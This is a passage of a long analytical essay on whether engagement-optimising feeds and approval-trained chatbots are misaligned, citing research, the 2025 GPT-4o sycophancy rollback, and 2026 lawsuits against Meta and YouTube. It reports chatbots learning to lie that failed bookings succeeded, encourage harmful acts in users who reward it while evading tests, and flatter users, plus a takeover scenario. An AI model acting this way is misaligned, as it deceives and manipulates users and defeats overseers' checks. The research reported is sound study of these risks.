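All the users in these three papers are simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations changed them. The results support the premise that training can find the strategy of changing users when that strategy is available and increases reward, but they cannot show that it increases reward with real people. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", which is a much more cautious position than the one in Russell's book.

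### Looking for the effect in real users

A year earlier, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, had asked a forum for effective altruists about Russell's passage. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from changing them would be lost in noise and outweighed by the larger, more immediate gain from showing them what they already click on.

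None of the respondents gave a measurement of the effect. One pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. This suggests some planning ahead, but it was unclear whether a myopic method would have done the same job. Another cited stories of people whose politics had changed after long exposure to partisan news channels. If news can do this, so can a recommender that steers people towards such channels, even if it doesn't plan ahead.

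In the most important reply, a commenter offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. This explanation and Russell's predict the same feed and the same effect on users, but they differ on what would happen if extreme content stopped making people predictable. The commenter guessed that training would produce the same system, because the content would still get immediate clicks.

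Later field experiments are relevant to parts of Russell's argument. Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X is good evidence that ranking can change some opinions, although Liu and colleagues' brief experiment with an imitation of YouTube found little effect. The trial on X cannot show that changed opinions made people more engaged, or that X's system had learned to change opinions.

People can also become more predictable to a recommender because it has better data, even if their tastes stay the same. The "sleep reminder" campaign apparently increased use this way. An experiment that measured only clicks could not distinguish the effect of better data from a change in tastes.

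A more direct test would randomly assign people to a myopic recommender or one trained for long-term engagement, then move everyone to the same feed and compare what they choose. zdgroff suggested a similar test in which the comparison group used no recommender. None of the field experiments described here did this. They support the premise that feeds can change people, but they don't show whether changing people increases engagement or whether recommenders have learned to do it.

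### Chatbots trained on approval

A short horizon offers less protection with chatbots. On a feed, a user decides whether to click before she reads the article, so reading it can't affect that click. But by the time she presses the thumbs-up button on a chatbot's reply, the reply has already influenced her. Training limited to the current conversation can therefore still reward flattery, deception or persuasion.

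Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users, which were themselves language models. They started with a small model that already had safety training, let it talk to the users, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that had received especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds:

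- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users could not see the error.
- When users in a therapy-like setting wanted to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, because in the simulation they enjoyed the experience and rated later replies more highly.
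- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Only the advice to unsure users closely resembles user tampering, because the chatbot changed what people did to get better ratings afterwards. In the therapy and political settings, it mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and the behaviour was not significantly worse than with horizons of one or two.

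They then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Training on ratings from paid workers makes such targeting harder, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

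Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

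No human users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up for the unsure users unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, showed how approval can mislead a company. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

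The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

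The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and this version was chosen because users came back more often.

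This episode closely parallels feeds because a company selected a product by how often people returned, and that measure did not reveal a fault its staff had noticed. The episode is evidence that users reward agreement, but it does not show that training had produced a way to change what they wanted.

### What research in 2026 adds

If ratings explained sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on people's preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. On all three tests, every model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92 percent of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

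Yang and colleagues therefore put more of the blame on the text and example answers that models learn from earlier in training. Feeds have no close parallel, since a recommender that ranks other people's posts does not learn a conversational manner from text. However, because these models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, the finding does not rule out a larger effect from the live users' ratings that OpenAI had added.

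Different forms of sycophancy may also appear at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied two forms in 13 versions of open models. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from those models but appeared in every version with further training.

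The two papers conflict on this second behaviour, because Yang and colleagues' text-prediction models gave up correct answers at rates of 59 to 78 percent. Yang and colleagues tested the models with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues sent a single objection to a multiple-choice answer.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, analysed three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest when the user was right.

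Personalization had a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before her question, 14 models' rate of inappropriate agreement with her rose by an average of about 7 percentage points. Feeds also adapt to each user, but they learn her tastes from her responses. The chatbots became more agreeable as soon as they had the profile, without training on her reactions.

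Such agreement might change people. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, which supports the premise that chatbots can change their users. For the rest of Russell's argument to apply, the changed users would also have to give better ratings or return more often, and training would have to favour agreeable answers for that reason. None of these three papers tested that.

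## Objections to calling the problem misalignment

Even people who agree that engagement-ranked feeds do harm disagree about whether to call the problem misalignment. Some critics think the word blames a machine for what a company wants. Others doubt that the feeds do harm, or that they have much in common with the systems alignment researchers fear.

### The feed does what its owner wants

Suppose a company asks its engineers to maximize advertising revenue, and they build a feed that does so but causes users to lose sleep. The software works as the company intended, and the problem is a conflict between the company's interests and the public's. A factory that dumps waste in a river to save money creates the same kind of conflict, and its pollution isn't considered a problem for alignment researchers. Societies have long handled such conflicts with laws, taxes and public pressure.

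Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept most of this but still use the word "misalignment". They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects.

Two of their examples concern Mark, who builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network. In one, he is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarization. This is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system a narrower goal than his own. In the other, he learns of the polarization and leaves the system as it is, so the failure is purely social. A direct failure can therefore become a social one without any change to the software, as soon as the operator learns of the harm and carries on.

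Economists would call the polarization an externality, a cost to people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. Suppose a platform can make its feed angrier in five steps, which earn it an extra 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, while each step costs the rest of society 5. The company takes all five steps and earns 30, costing others 25. Stopping after three would be better overall, because the fourth step earns the company less than it costs others. A tax of 5 per step would give the company a reason to stop after the third, though others would still bear a cost of 15. Korinek and Balwit likewise want society to weigh externalities against benefits rather than eliminate them all. But for real feeds, nobody knows how much each step costs society.

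The term "externality" fits compulsive use less well, because the woman who watches until half past twelve opened the app herself. Economists sometimes call a cost that people impose on their own future selves an "internality". Korinek and Balwit's two categories don't separate her from the rest of society, or her wishes at midnight from her wishes the next morning. The table makes both distinctions for a company that wants only revenue.

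| Principal | Feed that keeps her up late | Feed that promotes attacks on the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Aligned | Aligned, unless it drives away users or advertisers |
| User in the moment | Aligned, judging by what she watches | Aligned, judging by what she clicks |
| User on reflection | Misaligned | Often aligned, if she enjoys seeing her opponents attacked |
| Society | Misaligned if the lost sleep outweighs the enjoyment | Misaligned if people broadly agree that it does harm |

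The verdict for society is the hardest to reach, because majority voting can produce contradictory preferences. For example, three equal groups of voters might choose between an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and one that promotes constructive posts. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers chronological, then constructive, then engagement, and the third prefers constructive, then engagement, then chronological. A majority prefers engagement to chronological, chronological to constructive, and constructive to engagement. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few reasonable conditions, no voting method except dictatorship can rule out problems of this kind.

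Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially misaligned only if it goes against preferences that society broadly shares. Almost everyone would object to a feed that encouraged children to harm themselves, but people disagree about how much angry political content adults should see. A polarizing feed is less clearly misaligned by this standard than the example of Mark suggests.

Calling the problem misalignment does not have to imply a purely technical remedy. Bullock and Korinek, in *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech*, want recommenders' objectives to reflect broader social values, because maximizing engagement may undermine public goods that media companies have traditionally provided. *Functional Misalignment in Human–AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) applies the term to the gap between engagement-driven recommendations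 and users' reflective welfare, and recommends policy reform to close it. Korinek and Balwit say that society could set standards for AI systems directly, as well as for the companies that run them. An algorithm's lending decisions are easier to check for bias than those of many individual loan officers, and regulators might similarly find a ranking objective easier to inspect than a company's motives.

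### The harm is unproven

Rohin Shah checked the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had cited as evidence of harm. Two were to news articles, which he distrusted. The third was to a paper on what users believed Facebook's algorithm did, which he thought had no bearing on the claim that feeds harm relationships. The fourth was to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why anyone should blame recommenders for that rather than, say, email.

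In a separate post, Shah argued that many of the supposed problems existed before recommenders did. He also discussed an 80,000 Hours podcast with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media. The interviewer suggested that WhatsApp could serve as a control group because it has no adverts or recommender, and pointed out that it too has had bad outcomes. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and blamed it for mass lynchings, which Shah thought undermined Harris's case. But WhatsApp differs from Facebook in many other ways, so it is a poor control group. Its bad outcomes show that a platform can do harm without ranking, but ranking could still add to that harm.

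Vendrov conceded that the evidence was weak and said he should have made his uncertainty clearer. But he argued that some changes would be good even if recommenders had caused no particular problem, such as optimizing for what users value after deliberation or letting them state their wishes in ordinary language. Shah replied with ways in which each could go wrong:

- A company collects thousands of considered judgments, but too few to cover everything, and the system learns to recommend posts that encourage suicide.
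- The people who give the judgments disapprove of mindless fun, so the feed becomes useless to everyone who wanted some.
- Users ask in plain language for proof that their opponents are terrible, and polarization gets worse.

He argued more broadly that without a specific problem to solve, nobody can tell whether a change will help or hurt. That concern fairly applies to proposals to replace engagement with a worthier goal.

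Most of the feed experiments described earlier appeared after this exchange. They weaken Shah's case on polarization without refuting it, and weaken his case on compulsive use less. Shah himself recommended a paper that avoids overclaiming, Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021). Stray accepted that social media did not seem to be a primary driver of polarization at the country level, but thought its algorithms could be a useful place to intervene.

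A feed can also be misaligned without doing net harm, if it optimizes the wrong objective and so gives users less than it could. How much anyone should care then depends on the size of the loss.

### A feed has no intentions

Shah's other objection would hold even if feeds did serious harm. He saw AI alignment as centrally about a system that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its designers had not seen. He thought recommenders did neither, so work on them would teach researchers little about more advanced AI, and people who wanted to help with advanced AI should work on it directly.

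Vendrov called this the real crux. He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. They also constantly encountered new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments that alignment researchers usually studied. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Shah thought reinforcement learning usually amounted to repeating what had worked before, except possibly in the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go.

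The simulations described in the previous section partly support both sides. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program applied its strategy of irritating partisan users to types of user that were absent from its training, but it learned that strategy by simple trial and error, which is close to Shah's description.

How much this matters depends on what the example is used to show. Researchers can learn almost nothing from a feed about a machine that understands its overseers and plans to deceive them. But a feed can still illustrate a wrong objective, because a system can have one without having intentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, for instance, assumes only a process that keeps increasing a proxy.

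The argument that feeds are a good testing ground has also weakened since 2019, because researchers can now study chatbots, which are much closer to the systems they worry about.

### Nobody can measure alignment with users

When Vendrov and Nixon asked why recommenders were not already aligned, an engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender wrote, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Without a way to measure alignment beyond that, the engineer could not tell whether a change was progress.

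The engineer had found problems with the obvious answers. Few users rate what they watch, and hardly anyone uses the controls for customizing an app. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix served them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, would that mean they truly wanted not to have Netflix? The company also earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so in theory it is misaligned with its customers only if they spend their money on things they don't want.

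Another commenter had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led the commenter to watch more than they wanted. The commenter suggested, as a minimum standard, that a system is aligned if users are better off because it exists. This standard is stricter than a comparison with random suggestions, but a compulsive feed like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can still barely meet it.

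A third commenter proposed looking for better signals in behaviour. Netflix could give less weight to what people watch late in a session, then see whether they search more and rely less on autoplay. It could also ask people whether Netflix improves their lives and compare their answers with how often autoplay keeps them watching. Someone else suggested asking a mini-public, a small group of ordinary citizens who deliberate, to decide what a recommender should aim for.

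The argument from subscriptions is weaker for free feeds, because users never decide whether the service is worth paying for. Even a payment can be misleading evidence that users are better off with a service. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together kept using it while others were still on it.

Researchers have since made some progress on measurement. *Social Media Feeds Misaligned When Viewed Through AI Safety*, an October 2025 essay, describes a study by researchers at Michigan, Stanford and MIT that compared the values expressed in X's feed with those of its users. The feed favoured posts expressing stimulation and hedonism over posts expressing caring and universal concern. The essay treats this as misalignment, but a mismatch in values does not prove that the feed is failing its users, because someone can care more about kindness than about pleasure and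 still open X to be entertained.

The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate what people prefer and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges that justification and concludes that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. If that is right, the engineer's appeal to what people choose is as doubtful as the critics' appeal to what people want on reflection. Platforms could still identify some failures without a full theory of welfare. Under most theories, something went wrong when a user meant to stop at ten past eleven, stopped at half past twelve and regrets it.

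### The language hides power and business models

Critics from AI ethics make a political objection. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that describing harms as accidents, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does, assumes that designers are benevolent. Companies sometimes know that a system harms people with less power and build it anyway. Calling that harm an unintended side effect makes the company's decision look like a mistake.

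They test the vocabulary on real cases, such as the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. News coverage focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators instead blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check afterwards whether the drivers had been paying attention, but rarely did.

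Another of their cases is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations. A class action accused the company of violating customers' privacy. US law protects video records unusually well, so the customers had a claim, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have been so willing to compromise without that legal pressure. They contrast the case with screen addiction, especially among young people, which posed less legal risk to companies and had not yet meaningfully influenced their decisions.

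Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, took up the criticism again in a response to the International AI Safety Report. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that when people talk about aligning AI with what "we" want, "we" are in practice private companies. It mainly criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic, comparing their methods for teaching chatbots human preferences to focus groups. Such methods help to build products that people will buy, which is not the same as preventing harm. Similarly, a platform could survey its users, adjust its feed ranking so that fewer of them leave, and call the result alignment.

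This criticism is right about much of the field's early language, but a bad business model cannot be the whole explanation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform tries to benefit its users and still serves them badly. A public broadcaster with no advertising could make the same mistake, because its engineers could have good intentions and still not know how to distinguish a gripping video from a valuable one.

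A better objective is also not enough if nobody with power wants to use it. Facebook took three years to stop rewarding angry-face reactions, even though stopping did not reduce activity on the platform. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to have meaningful ways to object. Some alignment writers have also proposed including users in the design of recommenders, but a company can decline to include them.

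### Feeds say little about catastrophe

Many alignment researchers worry mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A feed seems a poor guide to this risk because its harms are mostly gradual and recoverable, and its owner can switch it off. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes harms that build up slowly, such as lost sleep and bad temper. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, has said that concerns about AI ethics are not as "existentially serious" as his own.

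Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, respond by widening the range of routes to catastrophe. They classify society-wide harms from AI by accountability, asking whether one group is responsible, what it expected and whether it meant to do harm. This gives six types. Two involve deliberate use as a weapon, by criminals or by states, and the other four require no malice:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is accountable for the technology.
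- **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect a major effect on society, as with a surprisingly addictive free product.
- **Worse than expected:** the creators expected a large effect but not a harmful one.
- **Willful indifference:** the creators foresee harm and allow it for the sake of something else, such as profit.

Critch and Russell's story for the third type describes an email assistant that resembles a feed. It suggests replies and explains them, and it learns from which suggestions people send. People send more suggestions when they are nervous, so the assistant learns to warn them that friends might take offence. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. Critch and Russell call this strategy "racketeering", meaning that a system creates problems that make people rely on it more. In the story, the developers wish they had asked users how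 they felt as well as counting how often they used the product.

Mark's two recommenders also fit this scheme. The one that dismays him is worse than expected, and his decision to leave the other running is willful indifference.

Critch and Russell describe how diffusion of responsibility could lead to human extinction. In their scenario, companies automate management and then everything else, because those that keep humans involved cannot compete. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they form a "production web" that needs no human workers or customers. Their objectives, learned from business leaders, combine profit, size and market share. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by the time people agree that it is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot stop it.

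Feeds share only one element of this story, competition over a measurable goal that nobody can easily abandon alone. No feed controls a food supply. The taxonomy shows how a feed could belong to the same category as a catastrophe, but Critch and Russell support it with fictional stories and don't estimate how likely those stories are.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives feeds a more direct role. She contrasts Ord's decisive kind of catastrophe with an accumulative kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She counts recommenders among the sources of these disruptions and compares their accumulation to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

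Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants built into recommenders manipulate people continuously, adapting to their responses. Fake content has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments cannot cooperate because trust is gone. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

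Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. She also considers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict. She agrees that it is complex, and calls for monitoring and simulations to find the points at which societies become fragile.

Feeds contribute only distrust to this scenario, while the cyberattack, unemployment and wars cause most of the damage. The argument also requires small harms to build up faster than societies recover from them. The experiments on feeds were too short to show whether effects on polarization fade or accumulate over decades. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later research, so it is still unknown how much feeds could contribute to a catastrophe.

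## How courts and regulators reached these harms without a protected group

Kasirzadeh compares small social harms to carbon emissions. Environmental law has long dealt with damage of this kind, which builds up from many minor acts and affects people who could not each prove a large loss. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, proposes environmental law as a model for governing AI.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

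Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, sorts harms by whose interests they damage. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest that society holds as a whole. If police use facial recognition that often misidentifies people of colour, the system harms those people individually and collectively. It also harms everyone's interest in living in a society that treats people equally, including people the cameras never scan.

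Under this scheme, the sleep one woman loses to a video feed is an individual harm, and the same loss across millions of users is a collective harm. Polarization is mainly a societal harm, and Smuha mentions it as a possible result of targeted political manipulation.

She describes three obstacles to challenging such harms in court. The knowledge gap problem is that people may not notice what an opaque system does to them, or may be unable to prove it. The threshold problem is that they may notice but find the loss too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. The egocentrism problem is that they may accept the practice because they like what they get in return, even if it hurts others. All three apply to a user who loses an hour's sleep watching videos they enjoy.

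European environmental law relies less on individual victims. Smuha picks out three of its mechanisms:

- **Public oversight.** Developers must assess the environmental impact of major projects before the authorities approve them, and the public can comment.
- **Public monitoring.** The European Environment Agency collects and publishes independent information.
- **Procedural rights.** Anyone can request environmental information from public authorities, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones, without showing a personal injury.

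She concedes that the harms of AI are harder to measure than those of an oil spill, which makes it harder to set standards and check compliance. The same difficulty later affected a court's decision about Meta's ranking.

American lawyers have mostly used older kinds of legal claim that don't require a protected characteristic or a comparison between groups, though each has other requirements.

### Negligent design: the Los Angeles verdict

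In July 2023, a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. She said the design of their platforms had made her use them compulsively from the age of six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations among the features she blamed. Thousands of people have brought similar claims, and the court chose hers as one of three test cases.

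The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows what K.G.M. had to prove. Two questions concerned negligence: whether YouTube was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. For the five questions on warnings, the jury had to decide whether YouTube knew or should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that users would not realise this. It also had to decide whether YouTube failed to warn users adequately, whether a reasonable company would have given an adequate warning, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in harming her.

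On March 25, 2026, the jury answered yes to all seven questions and also found against Meta. Good Morning America reported that the jurors split ten to two on every question, which is enough in a California civil case. They assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The $6 million award was $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

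The companies blamed K.G.M.'s problems on other trauma in her life. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, expects the same argument in most of the other cases and notes some evidence that social media helped her cope. But a "substantial factor" does not have to be the only cause, so the jury could accept that she had suffered other trauma and still find the companies liable.

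In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a second test case, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with a Florida teenager, who then dropped his claim against Meta days before the trial. Jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began in October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

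The verdict is weak evidence about ranking in particular. The question on the verdict form covered "the design or operation of YouTube" as a whole, so a juror who blamed only notifications and one who blamed only the recommendations would both have answered yes. The verdict also awarded money without ordering either company to change its feed.

Any pressure to change comes from the number of claims. If 5,000 people each won $6 million, the companies would owe $30 billion, and Goldman thinks the total at stake could be many tens of billions. But K.G.M. could bring her case because her injuries were severe. A user who regrets a few late nights would spend far more on lawyers than she could hope to win, which is Smuha's threshold problem.

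### Consumer protection: counting the people misled

A state can avoid the threshold problem by suing on behalf of the public. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the first phase of the trial concerned the state's Unfair Practices Act. The jury had to decide whether Meta's statements or omissions had misled people about the risks of its platforms.

The judge's instructions gave the jury a way to count a harm spread over many people. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For scale,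 about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram each month in early 2024.

None of those 75,000 had to show an illness or a large loss. But the wrong was the lack of honest information, and a company can correct that without changing its ranking. A user can also know exactly how a feed affects her and still watch longer than she intended.

The evidence showed that Meta's disclosures were poorly suited to the problem. The company publishes reports on how common rule-breaking posts are. The judge found these reports hard to reach from the app and inadequate as a warning, and an expert witness testified that they measure Meta's success by its own ability to detect problems. The reports would also reveal little about compulsive use, since a video can keep somebody awake without breaking a rule.

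Much of the New Mexico case concerned the sexual exploitation of children. Recommenders played a different part in this harm because Instagram and Facebook recommend people as well as posts. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, teenagers owned 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to adults it classed as groomers. A system that predicts whom a user will want to contact can recommend teenagers to groomers without anyone intending it. Because this harm is severe and has identifiable victims, the $375 million cannot be read as a jury's estimate of the harm from compulsive scrolling.

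Consumer law can also apply to a product's design itself, because many states forbid unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Massachusetts accuses Meta of both, and alleges that designing Instagram to induce compulsive use by children is unfair regardless of what the company told people about it. If that claim succeeds, disclosure would not be a complete defence.

Other states sued Meta together in federal court in California. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reported that the judge mostly refused to decide the case without a trial and scheduled one before an advisory jury. On August 26, 2026, Meta ended the trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which settled the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The payment averages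 about $360 million per state, close to the New Mexico penalty. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether ranking by engagement is an unfair practice.

### Public nuisance: the factory and its pollution

In the second phase of the New Mexico trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The state's statute also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and without lawful authority. Traditional examples include a sewage plant that contaminates groundwater and a junkyard that fills the air with smoke.

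A harm is a public nuisance only if it interferes with a right shared by the public, however many private victims it has. A standard legal treatise gives the example of a polluted stream. Pollution that kills the fish in a navigable river is a public nuisance because everybody has lost the right to fish there, but pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land.

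Meta compared its platforms to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not demolish it or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta on August 6, 2026. In this analogy, the platforms were the factory, the posts and adverts were its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were its pollution. The harm had also reached people who might never use Instagram, by disrupting lessons, crowding emergency rooms and overstretching police. IAPP's *A view from DC* likened the decree to the clean-up of a toxic waste site.

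On causation, the judge relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils alongside the medical literature. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He also estimated that social media accounted for 15 percent of the cases in which pupils slept less than eight hours.

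Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with testimony from doctors and teachers. A civil court only has to find causation more likely than not, so his conclusion does not settle the scientific dispute. Ward adjusted for the other influences recorded in the survey, but the randomized experiments described earlier are a reason to treat such estimates with caution. His figures also concern social media in general, not Meta's ranking.

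The judge gave two further reasons for holding Meta responsible. First, Meta was liable despite other companies' contributions to the harm, just as a polluter is liable if its own emissions are a substantial cause. Second, the law requires a defendant to take its victims as it finds them, so Meta was responsible even though New Mexico's teenagers also face poverty, violence and other threats to their mental health.

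Some of the evidence did concern the engagement objective. An internal presentation from 2023 described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it late at night, when it was likely to displace sleep. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, testified that Meta could optimize for other goals, for instance by asking users more often what they value and measuring value over longer periods.

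### What the New Mexico order changes

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He cut it to five years because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist, and he reduced the sum again to reflect other companies' share of the blame.

He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico.

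| Feature | Ordered change |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total time | At most 90 hours a month across both platforms |
| Recommended accounts | No recommending a minor's account to an adult who is not connected to it |
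| Autoplay and infinite scroll | None |
| Ranking of posts | None |

The time limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day. It would affect the heaviest users, since the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. A sixteen-year-old who watched from 11 p.m. to 12:30 a.m. every night would use only 45 of her 90 hours.

The judge agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations help to cause compulsive use. He gave three reasons for leaving them alone:

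- **Competition.** Nearly every platform uses these features, but only Meta was before the court. Restricting Meta alone could damage its business badly, and he thought such industry-wide features were a matter for legislators and regulators.
- **Speech.** These features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies. He thought notifications and like counts had much less to do with content.
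- **Vagueness.** He called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting the factory in receivership to reduce its pollution.

The third objection might be the easiest to overcome. Regulators often limit a factory's emissions and let its operators decide how to meet the limit. A state could similarly ask a court to cap the share of teenagers who are still scrolling after midnight, and leave the weights to Meta's engineers. Meta evidently had the data to estimate that share in 2022. A court might not accept this, because a cap strict enough to change the ranking would raise the speech objection again.

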